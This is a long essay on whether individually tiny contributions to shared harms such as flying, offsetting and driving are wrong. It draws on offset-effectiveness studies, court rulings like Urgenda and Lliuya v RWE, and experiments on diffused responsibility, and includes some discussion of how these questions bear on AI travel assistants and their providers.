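3. If some payment can excuse one act in the line, some payment can excuse the next, because any cut-off would be arbitrary.
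4. So some payment can excuse the arson.

They conclude that the supposition in step 1 is false, and that a passenger who offsets still acts wrongly if the flight was wrong to begin with. They allow that the passenger may still have a duty to pay.

Step 3 has the same form as the premise that one grain never makes a heap. People can reasonably believe that a gift makes up for a trivial wrong but never for a killing, even if they can't say where in between it stops. John and colleagues think a sharp boundary is too implausible to accept, but a sharp boundary for heaps is too, and nobody concludes that heaps don't exist. The argument also doesn't apply to Meg, who leaves nobody at greater risk.

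### If one flight makes no difference, neither does one offset

Some passengers say that their flying makes no difference because the plane would have flown anyway, yet they buy an offset because they think it will help. These beliefs are inconsistent. If adding 6.2 tonnes to the air makes no difference to anybody, neither does removing the same amount, and the offset achieves nothing. If the offset does reduce expected harm, the flight increases it by as much.

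It is consistent to hold the reverse, that a flight might do expected harm while an offset does nothing, because the two purchases go through different markets. As Barry and Cullity note, the buyer of an offset usually pays for trees already planted, so the purchase helps only by encouraging sellers to plant more. If sellers hold large stocks of unsold credits, these act like the buffers Budolfson describes in the meat trade, and one more sale may not lead to any planting. Empty seats are a similar buffer for airlines, so a passenger needs evidence about both markets before assuming that the offset cancels the flight's harm.

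An offset is also less visible than staying at home, since hardly anyone notices an extra line on a receipt. In *Do not ask for morality*, Broome argues that people who visibly cut their emissions show governments that they care, and that this matters much more than the emissions saved.

### How many credits are real

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (2023), Thales West and colleagues studied 26 projects in six countries that sold credits for preventing deforestation. As Cook and colleagues did for New York's traffic, they compared each project with a synthetic control, in this case built from similar forest areas without a project. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. The developers of the 18 projects with enough public data had expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020, but West and colleagues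 estimated that only 5.4 million, or 6%, matched real cuts in emissions. Verra, the organisation that certified many such projects, disputed the method, partly because the comparison areas may differ from the projects in ways that satellite data miss.

In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), Benedict Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects of several kinds with 51 studies of similar measures that didn't sell credits. The projects account for about a fifth of all credits issued, or nearly a billion tonnes. Probst and colleagues estimate that less than 16% of those credits represent real reductions. They found no statistically significant reductions from wind farms in China or from changes in forest management in the United States. The best results came from destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that some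 refrigerant factories produce as waste.

These rates change the London–Bangkok booking a great deal:

| Credits | Share that is real | Tonnes cancelled by 6.2 credits | Cost of cancelling 6.2 tonnes at $10 a credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest projects (West and colleagues) | 6% | 0.4 | $1,033 |
| Cooking stoves (Probst and colleagues) | 11% | 0.7 | $564 |
| All projects (Probst and colleagues) | 16% at most | 1.0 | $388 |
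| Avoided deforestation (Probst and colleagues) | 25% | 1.6 | $248 |
| HFC-23 destruction (Probst and colleagues) | 68% | 4.2 | $91 |

At 16% effectiveness, the $62 offset lowers the chance that the trip causes a death from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 850. Buying more credits doesn't reliably fix this, because individual projects can differ greatly from the average. If a passenger buys 39 credits from a project that protects a forest nobody planned to cut down, they cancel none of the trip's emissions.

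The low quality of offsets also weakens Broome's case for the duty. He argues that emissions are unjust partly because they are easy to avoid, and he relies on a price of $10 a tonne. If only 16% of the credited reductions are real, the price is at least $62.50 a tonne. That is still within the US range for the damage a tonne does, so the payment can be a worthwhile donation even if it doesn't cancel the flight's emissions. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* argues that an offset which removes only some of the risk still meets some of the duties we owe to particular people, and that this can outweigh the greater good a charity would do.

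Later assessments have been no less critical. Note's *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* reports that researchers at Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania reviewed the evidence for the *Annual Review of Environment and Resources* and called offsetting ineffective and its problems "intractable." They want most offsets phased out. According to ANU Reporter's *Low quality carbon offsets weakening global decarbonisation efforts*, another group, which includes the climate scientist Johan Rockström, wants governments to remove offsets from carbon pricing schemes and companies to cut their own emissions instead.

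Regulators have focused on what sellers tell customers. In November 2025 the European Commission announced that 21 airlines had agreed to stop claiming that a passenger's payment to climate projects could cancel the emissions of a particular flight. A 2024 EU directive goes further and bans sellers from calling a product climate-neutral based on offsets. National laws must apply the ban from 27 September 2026.

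### Adding an offset, offering one or saying nothing

An assistant that adds the offset by default spends the user's money on a cause the user didn't choose. EU consumer law lets buyers reclaim extra charges that a seller obtained through a pre-ticked box, and an assistant with access to someone's card should meet at least the same standard. On Foerster's account, the user also earns little moral credit for a default offset, because a person who never noticed the payment didn't make it out of concern for anyone.

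The objection about money disappears if the provider pays, or if an employer has chosen the policy for its own business travel. Either could also check projects more thoroughly than a single passenger can. But the receipt still has to be accurate, and "Your flight is carbon neutral" would be false for a typical $10 credit. Some users will also fly more readily if they think the harm is gone. If the credits deliver 16% of the reductions they claim, and more than 16 in every 100 buyers would otherwise have stayed at home, the offsets increase emissions.

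Offering an offset leaves the decision with the person who pays. The assistant can make the offer honestly if it describes the payment as a contribution to a climate project and adds that most such credits have delivered much less than claimed. Some users will then reasonably decline. If a user hasn't mentioned the climate, the offer is easy to ignore but does little good, so the assistant has only a weak reason to make it. If a user asks how to make up for the flight, the assistant should also explain what durable carbon removal costs and that the money could go to a more effective charity instead.

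Saying nothing about offsets costs the user no money and makes no claim, so it is better on both counts than a default offset with a false label. But if the airline's own page advertises a "climate-neutral" fare, an assistant that repeats the label in its list of options is making the claim itself, and should leave the label out or correct it.

The assistant can often do more by considering changes to the trip before offsets. Barry and Cullity point out that someone who wants to have fun can also choose a way that emits less and spend the savings on doing good. That probably won't work if the user wants to visit Bangkok. But if the user asked only for a warm beach in November, choosing a closer one that saves a tonne of emissions does as much as buying six average credits, and the user doesn't have to trust a forecast about a forest.

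## The Netherlands and RWE in court: a small share as a legal defence

Governments and companies have argued in court that their contributions to a harm are too small to make a difference. Judges have had to decide when a small share is an excuse and give reasons, and they treat large contributors very differently from tiny ones. Their rulings don't settle what is morally wrong, because judges also have to consider what a statute allows and whether a rule is workable.

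### Half a percent of the world's emissions

The sustainability foundation Urgenda sued the Dutch state for cutting emissions too slowly. In 2015 The Hague District Court ordered the state to reduce the country's emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Government policy was on course to cut them by 14 to 17%. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld the order.

The state agreed that climate change was dangerous and that the Netherlands should help limit it. But it argued that a stricter target would achieve almost nothing, because the country produced only 0.5% of the world's emissions. It calculated that a 25 to 40% reduction would save another 23.75 to 49.32 million tonnes by 2020, or 0.04 to 0.09% of global emissions.

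A percentage that small can still mean a lot of harm. By Bressler's estimate of one death per 4,434 tonnes, 23.75 million tonnes would cause about 5,400 deaths by 2100. The estimate for Australia's Scarborough gas project, which counts only deaths from heat in Europe, implies about 13 deaths from the same emissions.

The state also argued that other European countries would emit whatever the Netherlands saved. The Hague District Court cited research estimating that such shifts cancel 12% of a cut on average. At that rate, a Dutch cut of 100 tonnes would still lower the world's total by 88 tonnes.

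The Supreme Court of the Netherlands gave two further replies. The first relies on the carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit without exceeding a given level of warming. Every cut leaves more of the budget unused, so "no reduction is negligible." Here the court rejects the claim that the extra emissions make no difference.

The court's other reply would hold even if Dutch emissions made no difference. If a small share were a defence, nearly every country could use it, and the court thought that ruling it out gives the best chance that all countries will do their part. Like Skjerve and Lavik's argument that a community can have reason to discourage joyriding whatever the effect of a single drive, this reasoning is about the effects of accepting an excuse. It is less secure than the point about the carbon budget, because a Dutch court can't bind other countries, and rejecting the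 excuse in one country changes little unless courts elsewhere reject it too.

Neither reply determines how much the Netherlands should cut. The court started from the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects life and private and family life. Under the Convention, a state must take suitable measures against a real and immediate risk to those rights, as long as the burden isn't impossible or disproportionate. Since 2007, climate conferences had repeatedly endorsed cuts of 25 to 40% by 2020 for developed countries. The court treated 25% as the least the Netherlands could fairly do and left the choice of measures to the government. It therefore didn't have to calculate how much harm the extra cut would prevent.

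In a non-binding advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice said that linking one state's conduct to climate damage is harder than linking a local polluter to a dirty river, but not impossible. A state can breach its climate obligations without anyone proving a particular loss. To obtain compensation, an injured state needs to show a sufficiently direct and certain link, first between climate change and the damage and then between the damage and the other state's wrongful conduct. It can sue one responsible state without suing the others.

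### Wheelbarrows, organs and dust

In most legal systems, the usual test of causation is whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This but-for test works well when one careless driver hits one pedestrian. But when many people contribute to a harm that would have happened even if any one of them had not contributed, each can blame the others.

English judges rejected that excuse in *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), a case about a passage that several people kept obstructing. Lord Justice James gave the example of a hundred people who each leave a wheelbarrow on a path. Together the wheelbarrows may block the way, even though one alone may inconvenience nobody, and no owner can defend himself by saying that his own did no damage.

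*Lambton v Mellish* (1894) applied the same idea to noise. Two men ran competing merry-go-rounds with organs near a house, and the resident asked the court to stop the noise from both. Mr Justice Chitty granted the orders. If two people each know what the other is doing, and their combined noise is unlawful, a resident can sue either of them, even if that person's noise alone would have been tolerable.

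Both cases were about stopping conduct, which makes the small share easier to deal with. A judge who orders one owner to remove his wheelbarrow can give the other ninety-nine the same order without working out how much of the obstruction each one caused. English law also expects neighbours to tolerate a reasonable amount of inconvenience from each other, so not everyone who adds to a noise or a queue acts unlawfully.

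A claim for compensation concerns past effects more directly. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker developed a lung disease after breathing silica dust for eight years. Most of the dust came from hammers, and nobody knew how to prevent it. The rest came from grinding machines whose dust extractors the employer had unlawfully failed to maintain. The worker couldn't show that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from the grinders.

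The House of Lords allowed his claim because the unlawful dust had made a "material contribution" to the disease. Lord Reid explained that any contribution is material unless it is too trivial to count in law. The worker recovered his full loss because nobody had asked the judges to divide it. Later English courts have divided damages for such diseases according to how much of the exposure each employer caused.

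The rule in *Bonnington* fits a disease that develops from the accumulated dose, where each source adds to the risk or the damage. It doesn't show how to treat a contribution that adds nothing. *Thorpe* is closer to that case, because James was willing to assume that one wheelbarrow did no harm by itself.

### A Peruvian farmer and a German power company

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a glacial lake. He feared that ice falling into the lake could flood the town. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company, for a share of the cost of protecting his property. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, he first put RWE's share of emissions since the Industrial Revolution at 0.47% and later at 0.38%.

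If protective works cost €4 million (an invented figure), RWE would owe €15,200 for its 0.38% share. Under a claim of this kind, an emitter pays only for its own share of emissions.

The Regional Court of Essen dismissed the case in December 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court reasoned that the flood risk would remain without RWE's emissions, that the gases from all emitters mix in the air and can't be told apart, and that even a large emitter's share was too small to raise the risk significantly.

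On 28 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm (2025) rejected the appeal but disagreed with nearly all of this reasoning. It also used a but-for test, under which something is a cause if the result would not have happened without it, but it defined the result differently. The Essen court asked whether there would still be a risk of flooding without RWE. The appeal judges asked whether the risk would be as high, and concluded that it would be slightly lower. Venkatesh's point about problems that come in degrees applies here too, since a small contribution looks irrelevant only if one describes the harm as all or nothing.

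German law adds a second test, which excludes causes that lead to such a result only through a very unusual and unlikely chain of events. RWE said its emissions failed this test because they had not substantially increased the risk and nobody could have foreseen the danger. Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025) explains that the court found companies like RWE could foresee the danger by the mid-1960s at the latest. The court also found RWE's contribution substantial, because RWE is one of the largest single emitters in the world.

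That last finding compares emitters with each other rather than measuring their physical effects. Suppose 250 companies of equal size had produced all the world's emissions. Each would have a share of 0.4%, slightly more than RWE's, and none would stand out, but each company's gas would affect the glacier about as much as RWE's does. The comparison is better understood as a way to decide whom it is fair and practical to hold liable, given that every emitter contributes something.

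The court also counted the emissions of RWE's subsidiaries as RWE's own, because RWE controls them. Otherwise a company could make its share look smaller by splitting into more companies. RWE's power plants had complied with environmental law, but the court held that this didn't protect the company from a neighbour's claim. The court also didn't require neighbours to live close together.

Lliuya lost because the court was not convinced that his house was in danger. Its experts estimated a less than 1% chance of a flood reaching the property within 30 years, and didn't expect significant damage if one did. Verfassungsblog criticises these estimates because the experts left out rockfalls and based their forecast of ice falls on past ones, although climate scientists expect such events to become more likely.

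A single neighbour's claim is a poor measure of the harm from RWE's emissions. Suppose a flood that would destroy a €100,000 house has a 1% chance of happening. The expected loss is €1,000, and RWE's 0.38% share of that is roughly €3.80, even if climate change caused the whole risk. But the same emissions add to risks for people all over the world. The court had to decide only whether one of them was in enough danger to be entitled to protection.

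The claim failed on the facts, so the court's general remarks on liability were not necessary for the result. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green?* (2025) points out that such remarks don't bind other courts. Lower courts in Germany often follow them anyway. Cornerstone Barristers' *Principle of Corporate Climate Responsibility for Climate Damages Established* suggests that lawyers may use the reasoning on causation in British courts too. But no court has yet ordered RWE to pay Lliuya or anyone with a similar claim.

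### One man's share of a harm done by thousands

A court that holds a small contributor liable also has to decide how much the contributor should pay. The United States Supreme Court faced this problem in *Paroline v United States* (2014). Doyle Paroline had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed a woman known in court as Amy. Thousands of other people had seen images of her. She sought nearly $3.4 million for lost income and treatment under a statute that entitled victims to the full amount of their losses.

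Amy suffered because she knew that people around the world were looking at the images. She didn't know of Paroline, and her losses would probably have been the same without him. She would therefore have recovered nothing from him under the but-for test or, by the same reasoning, from any other viewer.

Five of the nine justices rejected that result, but they also refused to make Paroline pay the entire sum, which they thought would be out of proportion to what he had done. They told the trial court to set an amount that reflected his relative role. It could consider how many other offenders there were, how many images he had, and whether he had made or passed on any of them. The amount should be neither severe nor merely symbolic.

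These instructions are hard to turn into a number. If 10,000 people had possessed the images and split the amount equally, each would owe $340, which is close to symbolic. Chief Justice Roberts objected in dissent that there was no principled way to calculate Paroline's share, and concluded that the statute gave Amy nothing. Justice Sotomayor would have awarded her the full amount. In 2018 Congress set a minimum of $3,000 per defendant in such cases. At that rate, about 1,130 convictions would cover Amy's claim.

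*Paroline* shows that a court can hold someone responsible for part of a loss without finding that their part made a difference. But possessing the images was a serious crime and a wrong to Amy, whatever effect it had on her income. The justices only had to decide what Paroline owed her for that wrong, whereas it is disputed whether someone who drives to work does anything wrong at all.

### Where the defence succeeds

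The defence is most likely to succeed when the law sets a minimum size for a claim. Lord Reid's exception for trivial contributions is one example, and the Essen court relied on a similar idea, but neither sets a numerical threshold. One German court found RWE's share too small when it was estimated at 0.47%, and the next found it large enough when the estimate was 0.38%.

In American federal courts, small contributors often win because the plaintiff lacks standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that the court could help to remedy. In *Washington Environmental Council v Bellon* (2013), environmental groups sued to make Washington State regulate greenhouse gases from five oil refineries, which produced about 6% of the state's emissions. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the refineries' effect on the global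 climate was "scientifically indiscernible." The court treated doubt about whether anyone could identify the refineries' effect as a reason not to consider that effect at all.

The Supreme Court had been more generous in *Massachusetts v EPA* (2007). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, arguing that doing so would achieve too little, partly because emissions in China and India were rising. Five justices let Massachusetts sue. They said that governments usually deal with large problems in small steps, and that a domestic cut would slow the growth of global emissions whatever other countries did. They noted that American transport had emitted more than 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1999, over 6% of the world total. The other four justices thought the link between new cars and the state's lost coastline was too weak.

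The decision led to the 2009 endangerment finding, which the EPA repealed on 12 February 2026 together with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The EPA based its case for the repeal partly on the small-share argument. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations, Rescinds Endangerment Finding*, the agency concluded that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from vehicles would have no more than a "de minimis impact" on global temperature and sea level, and it called the standards futile and very burdensome. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) describes a separate argument that the relevant part of the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure.

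Scaling up the estimates for the Scarborough project, 0.0004°C and 484 deaths for 876 million tonnes, gives a rough check on the claim about temperature. If warming and deaths rise in proportion to emissions, 1.7 billion tonnes lead to the following:

Warming: 1,700/876 × 0.0004 = 0.0008°C for each year of emissions.

Deaths from heat in Europe: 1,700/876 × 484 = about 940 for each year of emissions.

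Even if the EPA is right that the effect on temperature is tiny, the harm isn't necessarily trivial. The agency used temperature and sea level as proxies for effects on health and welfare, which hides how many people are affected.

The wording of the Clean Air Act is also a difficulty for the agency, because the act covers vehicle emissions that "cause, or contribute to" dangerous pollution, and something can contribute to a danger even if removing it would not measurably reduce the danger. On the other hand, *Massachusetts*, which decided who could sue and whether greenhouse gases count as air pollutants, did not require the EPA to find them dangerous or to regulate when it expects little result. JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* notes that the repeal draws on the dissents from 2007.

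States, some industry groups, and health and environmental groups asked a federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the repeal, which took effect on 20 April 2026. E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* reports that the environmental groups asked for a 90-day delay so that the EPA could reconsider. In June 2026, the court was still scheduling written arguments, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). Davis Polk (2026) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court.

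Even then, the justices may not rule on the small-share argument. The law firm Van Ness Feldman explains that the EPA wants each of its reasons to be enough on its own to uphold the repeal. A court that accepted the argument about local pollution would not need to consider futility.

### Private persons

There is no well-known case of a court holding a private person liable for climate damage from ordinary driving, flying or heating. RWE's supporters warned that a ruling against the company would let everyone sue everyone, since everyone emits greenhouse gases. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm replied that only emissions far above the average can make someone liable, which excludes private persons and farms.

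The amounts involved give a practical reason for that limit. RWE's share of the €4 million flood defences was €15,200. Nolt puts each American's share of emissions at one two-billionth, which would come to a fifth of a cent. No one could collect that, and a trial would cost millions of times more. A court would have this reason to dismiss the claim even if the person had certainly done that much harm.

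Legislatures can deal with small contributions much more easily than courts can. New York can collect its congestion charge without showing that a car delayed anyone, and a city that bans idling can fine a driver without proving that the exhaust harmed anyone. Drivers are liable simply for breaking such a rule, so the no-difference argument is no defence. We can therefore infer little about whether an ordinary drive does harm from the fact that the law doesn't penalise it, since lawsuits may just be a bad way to deal with harms that small.

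### What follows for a provider

None of these rulings concerns an AI assistant, so we can only infer how they might apply to one. A user who drives to work faces no liability for adding to congestion or climate damage, and an assistant that plans the trip has no legal reason to refuse. The provider's legal position is less clear, because it sets the rules for a very large number of answers.

In the Urgenda case, the state objected that it didn't emit the gases itself. The Hague District Court answered that the state had the power to control the country's collective emissions. A provider has similar but much weaker control over its users' trips. It would be odd for a provider to defend a policy covering a billion requests by pointing out that each request is small, just as RWE couldn't rely on how small each subsidiary was.

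But even the total emissions from all the drives an assistant plans may be small by the standard that courts have applied to emitters. Suppose an assistant plans a billion rush-hour drives a year, each emitting 4.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Together they emit 4.7 million tonnes, about 0.01% of the roughly 40 billion tonnes the world emits annually. If users would have made 95% of those drives anyway, the assistant's planning adds only a twentieth of that amount, far below RWE's 0.38%.

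Companies whose customers produce the emissions have also had some success in court. In November 2024, the Hague Court of Appeal overturned an order that Shell cut its emissions by 45%, including those from the fuel its customers burn. The judges accepted that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but reasoned that it could comply with the order by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, which competitors would then sell instead. Similarly, if an assistant refuses to plan a drive, the user can plan it with a map on the same phone. The campaigners appealed the Shell ruling, so the issue isn't settled. A German farmer's case against Volkswagen, whose cars emit mostly when customers drive them, was also on appeal when Greenpeace (2025) described it.

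A provider is more exposed to legal claims when the harm is local. Suppose a navigation assistant sends 300 drivers an hour down a quiet residential street to save each of them a minute. Each driver adds little, like the man with one wheelbarrow, but the provider chose the route for all of them and may account for nearly all the extra traffic. A court might not call this a nuisance, because drivers have a right to use a public road. But the provider couldn't claim that its share was small, and it could end most of the harm by changing one routing rule.

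## A mouse's life decided by a group: how people judge small contributions

Judges have to give reasons when they accept or reject a small share in a harm as an excuse, but most people never do, although they face the same question whenever they decide how to travel or what to buy. Economists and psychologists have run experiments on when people excuse small contributions, their own or someone else's. Users bring these habits of judgement to an assistant, and a model trained on human writing may learn them too.

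### Eight people and eight mice

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people in Bonn, most of them students, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Before choosing, the participants watched a video of mice dying in gas. The study, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, appeared in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2020.

Of these participants, 124 decided alone. Anyone who turned down the money saved one mouse, which then had about two years to live in good conditions. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, and each group was responsible for eight mice. Each member could take €10 or refuse it without knowing what the others chose. If even one member took the money, all eight mice died. A refusal therefore changed the outcome only if the other seven members refused too.

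In a second experiment, participants chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, a single choice to keep the money cancelled the whole group's donation of €120.

| | Took the money alone | Took the money in a group | What happened in the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 46.0% | 58.6% | All the mice died |
| Charity | 39.7% | 58.3% | The charity received nothing |

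The difference for the mice is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the charity result is clearer (p = 0.004). In the mouse groups, 53 people gave up €10 without saving any mice.

Laboratories had bred the mice for research but couldn't use them. They normally gas such mice, so the experiment saved dozens of animals and killed none that would otherwise have lived. Participants learned this only afterwards.

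### What the participants believed

Falk and colleagues explain the difference with a calculation much like the one for the chicken. Let €10 be worth 1 to a participant, let c be how bad the participant finds the death of the eight mice on the same scale, and let p be the chance that the other seven all refuse.

Taking the money: 1 − c.

Refusing it: −(1 − p) × c.

Taking the €10 is at least as good as refusing it if p × c ≤ 1, where p is the chance of being pivotal and c is how bad the person finds the deaths, in multiples of €10. For someone who finds the deaths as bad as losing €40, c is 4, so taking the money is better if the chance of being pivotal is below 1 in 4.

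After the choice, Falk and colleagues asked the group members how likely it was that all seven others had refused. People who thought this more likely took the money much less often (the rank correlation was −0.54). That fits the calculation, but Falk and colleagues mention that a member who expects the others to be selfish may instead take the money to avoid ending up poorer than they are. To separate the two motives, the experimenters could let a random device, rather than the other members, determine whether a refusal counts.

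Deciding in a group doesn't necessarily lower the expected effect of a refusal. With eight mice at stake, a group member whose refusal has a 1 in 8 chance of changing the outcome saves one mouse in expectation by refusing, the same as a person who decides alone about one mouse. The median group member estimated this chance at about 10%, which implies 0.8 mice saved in expectation, and a quarter of the members estimated it at above 35%, which implies more than 2.8 mice.

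The true chance was far lower. If each of the others refuses with a probability of 41.4%, the share who did refuse, then

Chance of being pivotal: 0.414⁷ ≈ 0.2%.

Expected effect of refusing: 0.002 × 8 mice ≈ 0.017 mice.

At that rate, a group member gave up about €600 for each mouse saved in expectation, compared with €10 for someone deciding alone. So most members overestimated their influence, and some probably refused the money because of that mistake.

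Self-serving beliefs don't seem to explain the results. Falk and colleagues asked 87 people with nothing at stake to estimate the same chance for the charity groups, and the average estimate was close to the participants' own. When the charity groups learned that their donation was lost and then played again, the share who took the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people who decided alone.

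In a further version, the eight members chose in turn and could see whether anyone had already destroyed the donation. Of the 153 people who knew it was gone, only 8 still refused the money. They may have been following a rule against taking it whatever the result. In the mouse groups, 17.9% of the members who saw no chance of being pivotal also refused, so a minority seems to reject the no-difference argument in practice.

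Falk and colleagues compare the groups to officials who take bribes because they assume a colleague will take them anyway, and to countries that sell arms on the grounds that another seller would step in. An assistant that helps with a request because the user could get the same help elsewhere relies on the same reasoning. In the experiment, nobody gained more than €10, but Falk and colleagues estimate that the average participant found the death of the eight mice as bad as losing about €71. By their own values, then, the members would on average have been better off if everyone had refused. The €71 is a rough figure because it depends on an assumption about how such attitudes vary between people.

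### Four losers or thirty-two

The mouse experiment varied a person's chance of making a difference. Most everyday contributions also spread their harm over many people, and *One, Two, Many* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people take into account how many others are harmed. One participant, the decider, chose how many units of a good to provide. Each unit benefited the decider, a poorer participant (the receiver) or both, and cost each payer in a group a fixed amount. The group had 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 payers, depending on the treatment.

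Deciders provided less when there were four payers instead of one, but adding payers beyond four barely changed the average choice. *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (2016), a column by Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues about the experiment, describes a game in which each unit gave one point to both the decider and the receiver and took one point from every payer. With 32 payers, deciders provided 5.6 units on average.

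Gain to the decider and receiver: 5.6 × 2 = 11.2 points.

Loss to the payers: 5.6 × 32 = 179.2 points.

Selfishness explains part of this, but the pattern was similar when the decider had nothing to gain. *Us and Them* (2014), an earlier version of the study by Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, covered 383 students in Munich. Deciders who gained nothing themselves provided an average of 3.32 units with six payers and 3.40 with forty. The screen showed them the group's total payoff, so they didn't have to do the multiplication.

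Schumacher and colleagues estimate from choices across many such games that about 65% of people are insensitive to group size in at least one kind of situation. These people care about the payers, but they give a large group no more weight than a small one. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that people imagine one typical member of the group and respond to that person's loss. They point out that someone like this can sincerely give money to a needy stranger and also evade taxes, because the loss to any one taxpayer is tiny. A doctor may likewise recommend an expensive treatment of little value when an insurer pays, but not when the patient does.

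The example road with a million commuters shows how much this could matter for thinly spread harm. A driver who gives any large group the weight of four people would count the 40-minute total delay to others as four delays of 0.005 seconds, or 0.02 seconds. The driver can reach that result just by failing to multiply the delay by the number of people affected, without any argument about thresholds or imperceptible harm.

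The comparison is limited because each payer in the experiment lost enough to notice, and adding payers increased the total loss without making each share smaller. On a real road, a driver might disregard the delay because each person's share is so small, because the driver doesn't consider how many people are delayed, or for both reasons.

People can also respond more to the number of people affected when that number is easier to see. Each participant in the 2014 version saw only one size of group, and Schumacher and colleagues suspect that this kept the number from standing out. In a 2007 study, the economist James Andreoni had each giver decide about groups of several sizes. Givers valued a gift more when it reached more recipients, though less than proportionally. He estimated that giving the same amount to each of 32 people is worth about 11 times as much to the giver as giving it to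 one.

### A drop in the bucket

Deciders in those games ignored a number that mattered. People also sometimes consider how much of a problem will remain after they have helped, although this shouldn't matter. Their contribution can then seem worthless compared with the whole problem.

In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues reported experiments on how people value saving lives. Participants thought it more beneficial to save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 people than in a camp of 250,000. Other participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a grant of $10 million. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 for one that threatened 290,000, or about $1,100 and $100 per life respectively.

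The participants asked for 60% of the smaller group (9,000 people) but 34% of the larger one (100,000), so they weren't simply asking for a fixed share of the victims. Some may have had a good reason for their answers. If a disease kills 290,000 people, an institute that saves only 9,000 may be doing poorly compared with others that could use the money. That explanation doesn't work for the refugee camps, where the same number of people would live in both cases.

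In 2015, Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and Marcus Mayorga found that people expected less of a warm glow from helping a child if they also learned about other children they couldn't help. The researchers call the resulting loss of motivation pseudoinefficacy, because the help seems less effective even though it does the child just as much good. This differs from the no-difference argument, because a donor who feeds one child out of a million certainly makes a difference to that child.

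Some findings about giving have not replicated. In 2023 Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated a well-known 2007 experiment in which people gave more to one named child than to victims described with statistics. With about a thousand participants, they found no such effect. Their result is a reason not to rely heavily on small studies of how donors feel, though it doesn't test pseudoinefficacy directly.

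The Dutch state and the EPA made the same kind of comparison when they argued that the contributions at issue were small. This comparison measures how much of the problem would remain after a cut, which is useful to someone planning a complete solution, but it doesn't measure how many people the cut would protect.

### What if everyone felt free to do it?

The habits described so far make small contributions seem more acceptable than they may be. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied a habit that makes such contributions seem less acceptable, which they call universalization. People universalize when they ask "What if everyone did that?" and judge one act by what would happen if many people did the same.

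Their main test is a story about John, who fishes in a lake with other holidaymakers. A powerful new hook goes on sale. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John asks the others about their plans. In one version, none of them wants the hook because they already have enough fish. In the other, all 19 would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the lake. Either way, John knows nobody else will use the hook, so he can use it without depleting the fish.

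When nobody else wanted the hook, 76% of participants thought John could use it, compared with 44% when everyone wanted it. John's act has the same harmless result in both versions, so a difference in expected harm can't explain the change. Levine and colleagues excluded 394 of 1,000 people for failing the control questions, including anyone who doubted that the others would hold back. The result therefore describes those who accepted the story as written.

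They propose that people compare a world in which nobody feels free to use the hook with a world in which everybody does. In the second world, only those who want the hook use it. If m people want it and U(m) is how well things go for everyone when m people use it, then

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × [U(0) − U(m)] + β)).

The number τ sets how strongly the imagined loss affects the judgement, and β sets how strict people are when there is no loss. When nobody else wants the hook, the loss is zero, so the 76% result fits a β of about −1.15. For the figure to fall to 44%, the loss multiplied by τ has to be about 1.39.

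The formula avoids Sinnott-Armstrong's objection about remaining childless because it uses the number of people who want to act. If everyone felt free to have no children, many people would still have them. Levine and colleagues make the same point about becoming a dentist. Society would collapse if everyone did it, but few people want to.

Levine and colleagues tested whether participants objected to the hook only because the other holidaymakers' restraint suggested that using it was wrong. They described 20 people who wanted the hook but were personally committed to traditional fishing, and varied whether heavy use would damage the stock. 51% of participants allowed John to use the hook when heavy use would cause damage, compared with 93% when it wouldn't. The others' restraint was the same in both versions, so it can't account for the gap.

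Fairness is harder to rule out as an explanation. When the others give up something they want in order to protect the lake, John benefits from their sacrifice without sharing it, which is the kind of complaint Cullity describes. In a further story, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a motor oil that would destroy the fish if many people used it. He doesn't need the fish, so he gains nothing from the others' restraint. Even so, 71% of participants approved when the others had no interest in the oil, but only 42% did when the others wanted it. Free riding therefore can't be the whole explanation, though some participants may still have thought it unfair for John to use the oil while others who wanted it held back.

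Many people don't seem to universalize at all. Levine and colleagues asked another group to judge John's act for six different numbers of interested people. In this group, 55% always called the act acceptable and 18% always called it unacceptable. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly where the number of interested people passed the threshold for damage. Levine and colleagues tested their formula only on this 27%, so its good fit applies to a minority.

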